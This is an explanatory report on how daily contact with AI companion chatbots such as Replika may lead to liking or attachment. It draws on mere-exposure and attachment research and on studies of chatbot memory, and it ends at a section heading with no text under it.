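# How daily contact with AI companion products leads to attachment, and what their makers and regulators owe users

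## Companion products and the question of daily contact

An AI companion product is a chatbot that a company sells, or a person uses, for an ongoing social relationship. People talk to these chatbots for friendship, comfort, advice or romance, sometimes every day for months or years. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a paper on why people respond so differently to chatbots, cites studies of users who confide in them, form romantic attachments to them and grieve when they change or disappear. Other people use the same software as a tool and feel no such attachment. Part of the difference may come from how often a person talks to the chatbot, how much it retains from earlier conversations, and whether it is available at any hour. Companies control the last two and can influence the first, which is why the question matters to regulators as well as psychologists.

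Definitions of a companion differ. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) separates companions from other conversational AI by the relationship they offer, which may be friendship, mentorship, a family-like tie or a romance. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) also requires that the user customise the chatbot into a partner-like avatar and that the maker market it for friendship, support or romance. That narrower definition excludes a general assistant, however much a user confides in it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) offers a better test by defining a companion by its relational purpose, since companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software. Either the user or the maker can supply that purpose, so this report counts an assistant that someone talks to every night for company as a companion product.

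Replika is the clearest example of a companion product. Its users name an avatar, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and can make voice calls to it. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika launched in 2017 and grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. Character.AI, with about 10 million downloads from Google's app store, lets people talk and role-play with a large range of characters. ChatGPT is a general assistant, which OpenAI presents mainly as a tool for tasks. But when Manoli and her colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users each of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30 people, they found some who used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and others who used Replika as a writing assistant. Users of both products valued humanlike qualities, such as personalised replies, as well as constant availability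 and unlimited tolerance, which no human friend has.

### From ELIZA to language models

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program scans a sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence around it according to a template, and rearranges the pieces. It can turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without understanding what hatred is. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. In the published sample, when the user types only "Bullies", the program asks about a boyfriend the user mentioned several lines earlier.

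Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask an ignorant-sounding question and the patient will assume there is a reason for it. The speaker keeps a "sense of being heard and understood", but supplies most of the understanding himself. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on human–machine conversation and did not intend to invent the chatbot. His users treated it as a confidant anyway. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that students and colleagues typed out their personal problems after brief use, and that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum later wrote that he had not realised "extremely short exposures" to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional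 thinking" in normal people (quoted by Apprich in *Talking Machines*).

These are one man's anecdotes, and nobody measured anything, but they suggest that confiding in a machine requires neither weeks of contact nor a lasting memory. They don't show whether those users would have felt a tie to ELIZA a month later, and about forty years passed before researchers properly tested the effects of a month's contact.

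*Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) defines a "relational agent" as a program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. Bickmore and Picard built one, an animated exercise adviser called Laura, and randomly assigned 101 adults to three groups for a month-long trial. One group talked daily with a Laura that made small talk, joked, expressed empathy and referred back to earlier sessions. Another talked daily with a version without these behaviors, and the third had no Laura. On the last day, participants in the first two groups could say goodbye to Laura with a simple "Bye" or tell her they would miss her. In the relational group, 69% said they would miss her, compared with 35% in the non-relational group. The relational group also liked Laura more (5.21 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale) and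 more often wanted to continue. Three of its members begged the researchers to keep the system running.

Both groups were due to talk to Laura every day, so the difference between them comes from how the program behaved, not from how often they were supposed to meet it. The scores for the bond with Laura support this. Among people with the businesslike version, the average was 4.30 after a week and had barely changed some twenty days later, at 4.33. In the relational group it rose from 4.51 to 4.64. The relational version combined memory of past sessions with jokes and sympathy, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference. The warmer relationship did not make people exercise more.

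Bickmore and Picard also ran into a limit on daily contact, because they had written the dialogue in advance. They varied it a good deal, but most of the people they interviewed still found it repetitive at some point in the month, and some found it annoying enough to lose motivation. Later systems eased that limit. XiaoIce, a social chatbot from Microsoft, combined emotional understanding with a model of each user, and its designers optimised it for sustained engagement. Replika now combines language models with scripted dialogue. A language model generates a new reply each time, so a user can talk to it every night for a year without reaching the end of a script.

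### A week of use

This example describes an imaginary user whose habits come mostly from interviews with AI companion users in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026). One interviewee had about five sessions a week of 30 to 60 minutes each. Another described daily companionship, similar to living together, for half an hour or more.

On Monday evening a user tells her companion about a bad day at work and mentions some jasmine she has left out to dry. On Tuesday it asks whether the jasmine has dried yet. One interviewee praised this question because it followed up on a shared activity without the system announcing that it remembered. On Wednesday she cannot sleep and writes again at two in the morning. A friend would be asleep, or would answer and be tired the next day. The companion replies within seconds and shows no irritation at the third complaint about the same manager. She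 skips Thursday. On Friday she is happily singing karaoke when it asks whether she is okay, because it still has a record of her low mood. This also happened to one of the interviewees, who did not welcome it. On Sunday she and the companion talk for an hour.

Five sessions of that length total two and a half to five hours a week. Manoli and colleagues set the threshold for a highly engaged user at three hours, so her use is fairly heavy but not extreme.

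Session frequency is easy to count, but it can miss changes in how people use a companion product. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for 14 days as they used a companion agent with memory. The number of sessions per day showed no reliable trend. However, the opening account that users wrote in each session shrank by about 3.4% a day, or roughly a third over the two weeks, while their average rating of the agent's helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. People may have learned how little they needed to explain, or the novelty of writing at length may have worn off. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

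*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that companions are open around the clock at little or no cost, and that users need not worry about annoying them. Availability can therefore mean both that a product answers at two in the morning and that it never refuses, tires or asks for a turn to talk about its own day. Some companions also send the first message, a function that one person interviewed by Guo and colleagues had switched off.

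### How memory works

The companion's question about the jasmine comes from a saved note. A separate part of the system stored the note and placed it in the language model's context, the text that the model receives before it produces a reply. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to text, are the same on Tuesday as they were on Monday, so the model has not learned about her in the way that a friend would. The process is similar to a doctor reading a patient's file before each appointment.

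Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe three operations on such a store. Formation picks out from a conversation what may be useful later. Evolution merges the new material with the old, which can mean removing duplicates, settling contradictions and discarding what has little use. Retrieval then selects the part of the store that bears on the present message. In their notation the system's next action is

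*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

where *o* is what the system can currently observe, including the user's latest message, *m* is the material retrieved from memory, *Q* is the task it has to perform, and π is the rule, here the language model, that turns these into a reply. A good memory changes *m* from one day to the next and leaves π alone. Engineers can also write memories into the parameters themselves, but that requires further training.

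In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For the memory group, the system rewrote a running summary of all past sessions at the end of each day and added it to the model's instructions the next day. The control group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions.

Commercial systems are more elaborate. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, mostly things that users had told it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that from April 2025 a background process also drew up memories from past chats without being asked. A 2026 version keeps them up to date, so that after the trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the system looks for relevant context when this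 is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history for every reply, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Replika has a page where users can see stored facts about themselves, their pets and the people in their lives. What Replika calls a deeper system also draws on patterns in the whole conversation history and makes the companion more personalised the longer someone uses it.

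The chatbot can change for a user even while the model stays the same. Fabes and colleagues observe that a user at the five-hundredth interaction is responding to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one she met at the tenth, partly because of her own earlier messages. The company can also replace the model while keeping the store, so the new model has all the old facts but may have quite a different manner. A company may also use conversations to train later models, as OpenAI may with personal accounts unless the user turns the setting off. This training is separate from the memory that brings up the jasmine.

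### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of companion chatbots measure several things that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. *Liking* is the pleasure or approval a chatbot evokes, and a person can like one without minding its absence. In the strict psychological sense, *attachment* is a lasting tie to a particular figure whom a person seeks out in distress and misses when apart. Many surveys use the word more loosely, for any feeling of closeness.

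*Emotional dependence* means feeling that one needs the chatbot and becoming distressed without it. *Problematic use* means that the person cannot cut down, or carries on even though sleep, work or friendships suffer. Hwang and colleagues borrow three signs of problematic use: the activity dominates thinking and behaviour, the person needs more of it for the same effect, and stopping feels bad. *Loneliness* is the painful sense of having less companionship than one wants. It describes the person's social life as a whole, and researchers treat it sometimes as a reason for using a companion and sometimes as a result.

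The woman with the jasmine could score high on the first two and low on the rest. She might look forward to the conversations and turn to the companion on bad nights, yet still put the phone away for a week's holiday without trouble. Someone else might barely like the companion and be unable to stop using it. The three people who pleaded for Laura clearly wanted more of the program, but that alone does not show that they were dependent on it.

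### Which way the cause runs

A 2026 survey by Liu and others, cited by Fabes and colleagues, found that people who use chatbots more often tend to report stronger attachment to them. There are at least three possible explanations, and all of them could apply to the same person. Frequent contact may produce attachment, as each conversation adds familiarity and trust. Attached people may seek more contact. Or loneliness may produce both, since lonely people have more time to fill and more reason to bond with a chatbot. Other research that Fabes and colleagues review gives the third explanation some indirect support, linking loneliness to emotional connection with chatbots and to trust in them.

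A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether heavy use of a companion leads to attachment or attachment leads to heavy use. Following people over time helps because it shows which came first, but a divorce or a move to a new city can increase both in quick succession without either causing the other. People who dislike a companion also tend to stop using it, so a sample of long-term users contains mostly people it suited. Their warmth toward it may be due as much to this selection as to the effects of long use.

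Memory also makes the effect of frequent contact harder to measure. In ordinary use, people who talk to a companion more often also give it more to store, so personalisation rises with frequency, and a study that counts only sessions may attribute to repetition an effect caused by memory. An experiment can separate the two. Akbulut and colleagues did this by giving every group the same schedule and varying what the chatbot carried over.

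Random assignment also deals with loneliness, since chance spreads lonely people evenly across the groups, but it takes away participants' choice about using the product. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with daily reminders. Talking because a study requires it is different from choosing to talk, and the paper's title suggests that the difference affects the result.

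A remedy such as a daily limit on use would also have different effects under the three accounts. If contact produces attachment, the limit should weaken the bond or keep it from forming. If attachment drives contact, the limit will mostly leave attached people missing the companion. If loneliness causes both, the limit will take away some of the user's company without easing the loneliness.

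## What mere-exposure research predicts

The idea that contact alone produces attachment resembles a well-known finding in psychology called the mere-exposure effect. People tend to like a thing more after encountering it several times, even when they gain nothing from the encounters. If the effect applies to companion products, some of a user's warmth toward a chatbot comes from the number of conversations alone, regardless of what the chatbot said.

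In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure to a stimulus is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it. He used "mere exposure" to mean a condition that only lets the person perceive the stimulus.

Some of Zajonc's evidence was correlational. He asked 100 students to pick the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in all but 28 pairs they preferred the word that was more common in print. Zajonc saw that causation could run either way in evidence of this kind. People may like roses because there are so many of them, or growers may plant so many because people like them. So he ran experiments using things his participants had never encountered.

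In an experiment by Zajonc, 72 people practised pronouncing seven-letter words they believed were Turkish. Each person saw two words 25 times, two 10 times, and others five times, twice or once. They then guessed how good each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good), and did the same for two words they had never seen. Zajonc varied which words each person saw most often, so one person's most familiar word was new to someone else. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice.

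Practice at pronouncing the words might have explained this, so he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants looked at for two seconds at a time but did not pronounce. Eleven of the twelve characters showed the effect. He also used yearbook photographs of men, and participants rated how much they might like each man. Nine of the twelve photographs showed the effect.

The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If *n* is that number, then

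liking = *a* + *b* log *n*

where *a* is liking after one exposure and *b* is the strength of the effect. Going from one exposure to ten adds as much liking as going from ten to a hundred.

### Why repetition might produce liking

Zajonc explained the mere-exposure effect by proposing that new things make people and animals slightly wary, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. He measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people watched words appear on a screen. Their response to a word shrank as it was repeated and levelled out after seven or eight showings. This fits his explanation, although a shrinking response could also mean people were losing interest.

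The best-known explanation today is based on fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. A familiar face or word takes less effort to process, and that ease feels mildly pleasant. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) describes a version in which people notice the ease, don't connect it with their earlier encounters, and conclude that they like the thing.

If that is right, the effect should shrink when people know why something feels familiar. The evidence on this is split. Bornstein and Craver-Lemley, in *Mere exposure effect*, a review of the field, conclude that stimuli produce more liking when people perceive them without awareness. But *Exposure Is Not Enough* points out that the unnoticed stimuli in earlier experiments were usually also shown most briefly, and brief exposures tend to have larger effects anyway. With equal durations, its experiments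 found an effect only when people were aware of what they saw. The disagreement matters for companions because a user knows she talked to hers yesterday. If the effect depends on a mistake about where the ease comes from, it should be weaker for her.

Mrkva and Van Boven instead favor the explanation that frequent things stand out from their surroundings. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when the others in the series appeared three times and 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times. Because those experiments may have differed in other ways, they also ran their own, varying how often a picture and its competitors appeared. Relative frequency raised liking, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. If this carries over to conversation,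 an hour a day with a companion should increase liking for it more in someone who talks to few other people.

### How liking rises and falls

In 1989 Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments on mere exposure and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking, a moderate effect by the standards of psychology. The effect was strongest in experiments with about 10 to 20 presentations. It was not significant when experimenters showed people a single stimulus repeatedly instead of mixing several in one series, which makes the result harder to apply to a person with one companion.

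A later meta-analysis, *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017), contradicts that point. Across 268 curves estimated from 81 articles, liking rose with repetition, peaked and then fell, whether people saw one stimulus or several. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard, and Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing explanation accounts for all the findings. *Headlines win elections*, a study of invented news outlets, puts reliable gains at about 10 presentations and possible reversals at 30 or more.

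Boredom is the usual explanation for the fall in liking. Repetition first makes a thing easier to process and less threatening, then makes it dull. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* adds that people learn simple stimuli faster, so they may get bored sooner with a plain shape than with a complicated picture.

The effect of repeated exposure also depends on how much people like something at first. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant with repetition, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. Repeated use may therefore not make a companion more likeable to a user who finds it irritating on the first evening, or much more likeable to one who is already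 delighted with it.

### From pictures to people

In the best-known test with real people, Richard Moreland and Scott Beach had four women attend a university course 0, 5, 10 or 15 times over a semester without speaking to the other students. When the students rated the women afterwards, they preferred those who had attended more often.

In later laboratory experiments, seeing a face more often did not make people expect to like the person more. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 neutral faces a varying number of times. After a break of five to ten minutes, they rated those faces and 24 new ones for how much they would like the person. The data gave substantial evidence against an effect of repetition. The ratings did show a preference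 for younger faces, so the method could detect differences. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say whether they like someone from a face alone, which would matter less once they knew the person. They also suggest that the mere-exposure effect may be weaker than early studies indicated.

The women in the classroom never spoke. When people talk, they learn about each other, and psychologists have disagreed sharply about whether that makes them like each other more. Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007), in *Less is more*, argued that on average it makes them like each other less. In their account, we know little about a stranger and optimistically assume that the person is like us. Eventually we find a difference, and from then on we tend to read new information as further evidence of difference.

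In one experiment, people read 4, 6, 8 or 10 traits drawn at random from a list of 28 and rated how much they would like someone with those traits. Longer lists went with less liking (correlation −0.23), but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to almost zero. The same researchers found this pattern among 304 online daters who, according to Live Science's *Online Dating*, each rated a potential date described by between one and ten traits. They also compared daters who were about to meet someone with others who had already been on the date. Krakovsky (2007) reports in *Ambiguity Promotes Liking* that most of those still waiting rated their prospective date between 6 and 10 out of 10. Those who had been on the date gave lower ratings.

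Harry Reis and his colleagues thought reading a list of adjectives was a poor substitute for getting to know someone. Their 2011 paper, *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction*, describes two experiments in which same-sex strangers talked to each other. In the face-to-face experiment, 25 pairs worked through either two questions about themselves, which took about two minutes, or six, which took about six and a half. Attraction, a combined score for liking, similarity, closeness and wanting the other person as a friend, averaged 3.55 out of 7 after the shorter conversation and 4.17 after the longer one.

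The other experiment looks much like using a companion product. Reis and colleagues randomly assigned 110 pairs of students to chat online one, two, four, six or eight times, about once a day for 10 to 15 minutes. The students typed under anonymous screen names and could talk about anything. Attraction rose with the number of chats, as did most of the other measures.

| Number of chats | Partner's responsiveness (1–7) | Comfort and satisfaction (1–5) | Pairs in which someone wanted more contact | Pairs in which someone later tried to make contact |
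|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 3.11 | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.62 | 41.2% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 52.4% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 3.44 | 3.66 | 51.6% | 26.7% |
| 8 | 3.29 | 3.77 | 62.5% | 31.3% |

About three-quarters of the rise in responsiveness and in comfort came between one chat and two. Responsiveness here means how much people felt their partner understood and cared about them. In the statistical analysis, responsiveness and comfort accounted for the link between the number of chats and attraction. People's feeling that they knew each other also accounted for the link when Reis and colleagues tested it alone, but not when they tested it alongside the other two. The researchers did not vary any of these feelings separately, so the analysis cannot prove which of them caused the liking.

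The students had to finish their chats to get course credit, so nobody could drop a dull partner after the first evening. That makes the experiment less like ordinary life, but it also removes the selection that makes data on long-term companion users hard to interpret. Norton's dating study also had a selection problem. *In Live Interaction, Does Familiarity Promote Attraction or Contempt* (Reis, Maniaci and colleagues, 2011) points out that the people who gave ratings after a date had come back to the dating site, which those with a promising new partner had less reason to do. It also notes that a longer random list of traits is more likely to include a bad one, such as "boring", and that bad traits weigh more heavily than good ones.

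Later attempts to replicate Norton's trait-list result have mostly failed. After one failure in 2013, Norton, Frost and Ariely (2013) defended the effect in *Less is often more, but not always*, but accepted that it has exceptions. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) then ran a much larger replication with 801 students, reported in *Does learning more about others impact liking them*. They found a correlation of 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06, compared with the original −0.23. Participants liked a person with four known traits more than one with eight, but no other comparison fitted the pattern.

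The claim that information as such lowers liking therefore has little support left. But the replication also used lists, so the case that conversation raises liking rests more on Reis's two experiments, neither of which went beyond eight chats. Reis and colleagues expect familiarity to matter most at the beginning and to lose influence as other factors, such as how rewarding the other person is, become more important. The two camps eventually wrote a paper together, *When Does Familiarity Promote Versus Undermine Interpersonal Attraction*, which proposes that the effect depends on the stage a relationship has reached, from awareness of the other person through surface contact to mutuality.

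### What follows for a daily companion

Taken at face value, the theory predicts that a user's liking for a companion will rise quickly at first and then more slowly. At five sessions a week, the woman with the jasmine reaches her tenth session after two weeks. On Zajonc's curve, her liking would take another eighteen weeks, until her hundredth session, to rise by the same amount again. A limit that halved her sessions would lower her liking by *b* log 2, however many she had already had, which is only about a fifth of the gain between the first exposure and the twenty-fifth.

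If a user's liking for a companion follows the curve that Montoya and colleagues found, it would eventually stop growing and then decline. The complaints about Laura's repetitive dialogue fit this prediction, and trials that track liking for an AI over several weeks can test it more directly. Hours of use would be a poor substitute for ratings of liking. Zajonc cites work by Albert Harrison in which people least liked the stimuli they explored most, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. People who spend many hours with a companion in the first week may be mostly curious about it.

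The timing of the decline is hard to predict because it is unclear what counts as one exposure. A daily user reaches 30 exposures in about a month if each session counts as one, but may reach 30 on the first evening if each reply does. Zajonc's participants looked at the same character for two seconds, whereas a companion session can last an hour and differ from every other session. The companion's name, avatar and perhaps some turns of phrase stay the same, and people could tire of these while still enjoying the conversation. Complex stimuli seem to bore people more slowly than simple ones, so users should take longer to tire of a chatbot that varies its replies than of a scripted one.

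A companion also responds to what the user does. When she complains about her manager and gets the sympathy she wanted, she is rewarded, and Zajonc treated reward as a separate influence that can add to the effect of exposure. He had already warned that studies of social contact could not separate the liking caused by exposure from the liking caused by everything else that happens when people interact. The same problem applies to chatbots. Reis's experiment is the better guide here, since its participants exchanged typed messages with a partner who answered them, and liking grew along with the sense that the partner was responsive. A companion that remembers earlier conversations and never loses patience could provide much of that sense. It might also avoid the disappointments that Norton described, because a user would discover fewer differences between herself and a chatbot that adapts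 to her. However, Reis's students knew they were talking to other people, so the results may not hold for chatbots.

None of this research predicts that a user will be distressed when the companion is gone. The experiments measured how much people liked something or, at most, whether they wanted more contact with it. They didn't test whether people missed a familiar face once it was removed, and missing a particular figure is part of what separates an attachment bond from liking. Zajonc came closest to the subject when he cited Robert Cairns's argument that animals form social attachments simply through continued exposure to one another, and tend to stay near whatever they have been exposed to. But a much weaker tie could also explain staying near something. Zajonc also describes a series of tests by Abraham Maslow, who at the end asked his students, by then used to their places in the room,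 whether anyone wanted to change seats. No one did, but preferring a familiar seat doesn't mean they would have grieved to lose it.

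## What attachment research counts as a bond

Attachment theory starts from what happens when a familiar figure leaves. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded it, argued that evolution favoured infants who cry for a missing caregiver, search for them and cling to them. Human babies cannot feed or protect themselves, and *Attachment Through the Life Course*, a Noba textbook chapter, explains that in Bowlby's account those who stayed near an adult were more likely to live long enough to have children. Harry Harlow's experiments gave early evidence that infants bond through the comfort of contact as well as through food.

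In Bowlby's theory, attachment regulates a child's closeness to a caregiver, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. *Adult Romantic Attachment* (Fraley and Shaver, 2000) describes how a child plays and explores when the caregiver seems nearby and responsive. Illness, fear or separation triggers attachment behaviour, from a quick look around to crying and clinging, which stops once the child is close to the caregiver again. Over many such episodes, the child forms "working models", or expectations about whether other people will come when needed. Repetition matters here too, but unlike in mere exposure, its effect depends on how the caregiver responds. A child who repeatedly encounters a cold or unpredictable adult learns not to count on anyone.

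### The four functions

Researchers usually identify a bond by what the attachment figure does for the person. *Casting a Wider Net* (Aviles and Zeifman, 2021) lists four features. The person tries to stay close to the figure (proximity maintenance), turns to it for comfort when distressed (safe haven), gains enough confidence from it to go off and do other things (secure base), and is upset when separated from it (separation distress). Fraley and Shaver treat separation distress as part of proximity maintenance, so they count three.

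Mary Ainsworth gave a stricter definition in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989). She began with a broader category, the affectional bond, which is a lasting tie to a particular person whom nobody else can replace. Someone with such a bond wants to be close to that person, is distressed by unexplained separation, takes pleasure in reunion and would grieve a permanent loss. In an attachment, the person also gets security from the partner and can leave the partner's side with confidence. Because some attachments are insecure, Ainsworth also counted bonds in which someone seeks this security without finding it. A mother's bond to her baby is not normally an attachment, because she does not rely on the baby for her own security.

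By this definition, grief alone does not establish an attachment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Their grief suggests a bond of some kind, but whether that bond was an attachment depends on what the companion did for them before the update.

Ainsworth also held that a bond, unlike a relationship, belongs to one person rather than two. If so, a chatbot's lack of feeling for its user does not rule out the user's attachment to it. She thought people could become attached to teachers, coaches, priests and therapists, who need not be attached in return, but all her examples were human.

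Her requirement that nobody else can replace the figure is harder to apply to software. Hwang and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the users saw it differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. Their views of their own companions also strongly predicted their views of the generic chatbot. Some of the response to a companion therefore seems to come from the user's habits and expectations, which carry over to other chatbots. But users who describe two chatbots in similar terms may still not accept one in place of the other.

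The woman with the jasmine uses her companion as a safe haven when she writes to it at two in the morning, and she also seeks it out on ordinary evenings. She skips Thursday without apparent distress. Evidence of a secure base would have to come from the rest of her life, for instance if she finally confronted her manager because she knew she could talk to the companion afterwards.

### How long a bond takes to form

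Babies take about six months to become attached, even with daily care. Ainsworth describes how their cries are at first directed at nobody in particular, and how they gradually learn to tell people apart. Around the middle of the first year, they can keep the caregiver in mind when she is out of sight, and separation distress begins.

In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver proposed that romantic love is also an attachment process, governed by the same system. Hazan and her colleagues later asked people of different ages whom they liked to be near (closeness), whom they turned to when upset (safe haven) and whom they relied on as a base (secure base). Children mostly named their parents, while adolescents and adults tended to name close friends or romantic partners. In their model, these functions move to a new figure one at a time, in that order. Fraley and Shaver, who cite Hazan and Debra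 Zeifman's 1994 work among their sources for these criteria, consider a relationship with all the functions the best candidate for a true attachment.

Chris Fraley and Keith Davis used a modified version of these questions with young adults in 1997 and found that romantic attachments took about two years on average to develop. *Making of romantic attachment bonds* (2011) gives separate times for the functions: people came to prefer their partner for closeness and comfort about four months after committing to the relationship, but took more than two years to prefer the partner as their main secure base. Vicary, Heffernan and colleagues (2012), in *Attachment Features and Functions in Adult Romantic Relationships*, found the same order but were less sure of the pace. When they followed people over time, the functions changed rather little once they accounted for age and the length of the relationship.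 They suggested that bonds may form faster than researchers had assumed.

Chatbot trials are short by comparison. Bickmore and Picard's trial of Laura lasted a month, and the Google DeepMind memory trial lasted five days. A four-week trial ends about three months before people in a new romantic relationship usually come to prefer their partner for comfort, and it covers less than a twentieth of the time they take to treat that partner as a secure base. The absence of a secure base in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that one would never form.

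The timetable shows when people came to *prefer* a partner to everyone else, but someone may go to a new partner for comfort long before that. A trial of a few weeks could therefore detect the beginnings of a bond, especially closeness and safe haven.

It is also unclear whether a bond formed by text can become as strong as one between people who touch. Aviles and Zeifman think that close physical contact may be the foundation of attachment. They cite an experiment in which married women under threat of electric shock showed a weaker neural response to the threat when they held their spouse's hand. Holding a stranger's hand also weakened the response, but by less. In another study, people felt more secure when they imagined the touch of a close friend or partner, though a partner's actual touch had a larger effect. Aviles and Zeifman call digital communication a meagre substitute for physical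 closeness between people who already love each other.

But they also describe a way of becoming close that could apply to a chatbot. They consider a sequence of distress and relief central to attachment, and suggest that this may be why confiding in someone brings people closer, because it makes the speaker vulnerable and a kind response then brings relief. Complaining to a chatbot late at night and getting a sympathetic reply follows the same sequence. Since a companion is available at any hour, users can repeat this sequence with it far more often than with a friend.

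### Why heavy use is a poor measure of a bond

If this account is right, conversations held in distress should do more to create a bond than casual ones. Ten conversations on bad nights could strengthen the bond more than a hundred about dinner, and a study that only counts sessions would miss the difference. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly points out that people who use conversational AI the same amount can be using it for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

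A strong bond may reduce contact. Attachment behaviour stops when the person feels safe again, and Ainsworth observed that children of three or four who trust their mother's plans can tolerate longer separations with less distress. A user with a secure attachment to a companion might open the app less often over the months. Someone who has to check it every hour could be anxious or just have a strong habit.

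Separation distress has a different weakness as a measure of attachment. The sociologist Robert Weiss suggested that the best sign of an attachment may be prolonged distress after a relationship ends. Fraley and Shaver point out that anxious people suffer more from both temporary separations and permanent losses, so this measure would make them appear more attached than secure people. Ainsworth played down the idea of attachment "strength" partly for this reason. Measures of comfort and security may be biased the other way, since secure people are more likely to report getting both from their partners.

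A survey of how much people would miss their companion chatbot partly measures how anxious they are about relationships in general. Random assignment removes much of this bias, which is one reason to give more weight to trials that measure separation distress, such as the one by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues.

### From partners to chatbots

In 2022 Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina applied attachment theory to interviews with Replika users. According to a summary by Fabes and colleagues, they found that distressed and isolated people could form attachment bonds with a chatbot that gave them emotional support and a feeling of security. This fits the theory well, because distress activates the attachment system. But interviews with existing users cannot show how common such bonds are.

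Questionnaires reach more people, but many measure attachment style instead of the presence of a bond. Hazan and Shaver's original questionnaire asked people which of three descriptions fitted them best. The anxious one included the sentence "I often worry that my partner doesn't really love me". Agreeing with it indicates what a person expects from a partner, but not whether the partner serves as a safe haven or a secure base. Later researchers mostly replaced the three types with two dimensions, anxiety (worry about rejection or abandonment) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness).

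Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio applied these two dimensions to AI in a scale published in 2025. Anxiety means needing reassurance from an AI and worrying that its responses will fall short, while avoidance means discomfort with being close to it. Neither dimension corresponds to any of the four functions. A person could score high on avoidance because she has no bond with any chatbot and does not want one.

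Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed another scale in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. The scale has three components, and people's scores are stable when they retake it. Higher scores were associated with loneliness, social anxiety and anxious attachment, but also with positive wellbeing, so a high score is not in itself a sign of harm. The stable scores show that the scale measures something consistently, but not that it measures a bond in Ainsworth's sense.

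All such scales depend on people recognising their own behaviour. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of participants treated the chatbot as a companion in their logged conversations, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some of the rest may have been too embarrassed to say so, or may have counted a friendly chat during homework as homework.

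Many researchers describe the tie to a chatbot as *parasocial* instead. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term for the feelings audiences develop for television and radio performers. Viewers feel they know a presenter who doesn't know they exist. Hwang and colleagues note that chatbots differ because they talk back. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* adds that a chatbot adapts to the user, which creates a stronger illusion of reciprocity than a broadcast performer can.

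"One-sided" can therefore mean that the other party does not respond, as with the presenter, or that it responds to everything the user types but nothing shows that it cares about her, as with the chatbot. Neither settles whether the person is attached, because "parasocial" describes what comes back from the other side, while attachment depends on what the person gets from the figure, as set out in the four functions. A fan who looks forward to a weekly programme has a parasocial relationship but probably no attachment. Someone who turns to a chatbot whenever she is frightened has at least one part of an attachment, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

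### The dispute over the word "attachment"

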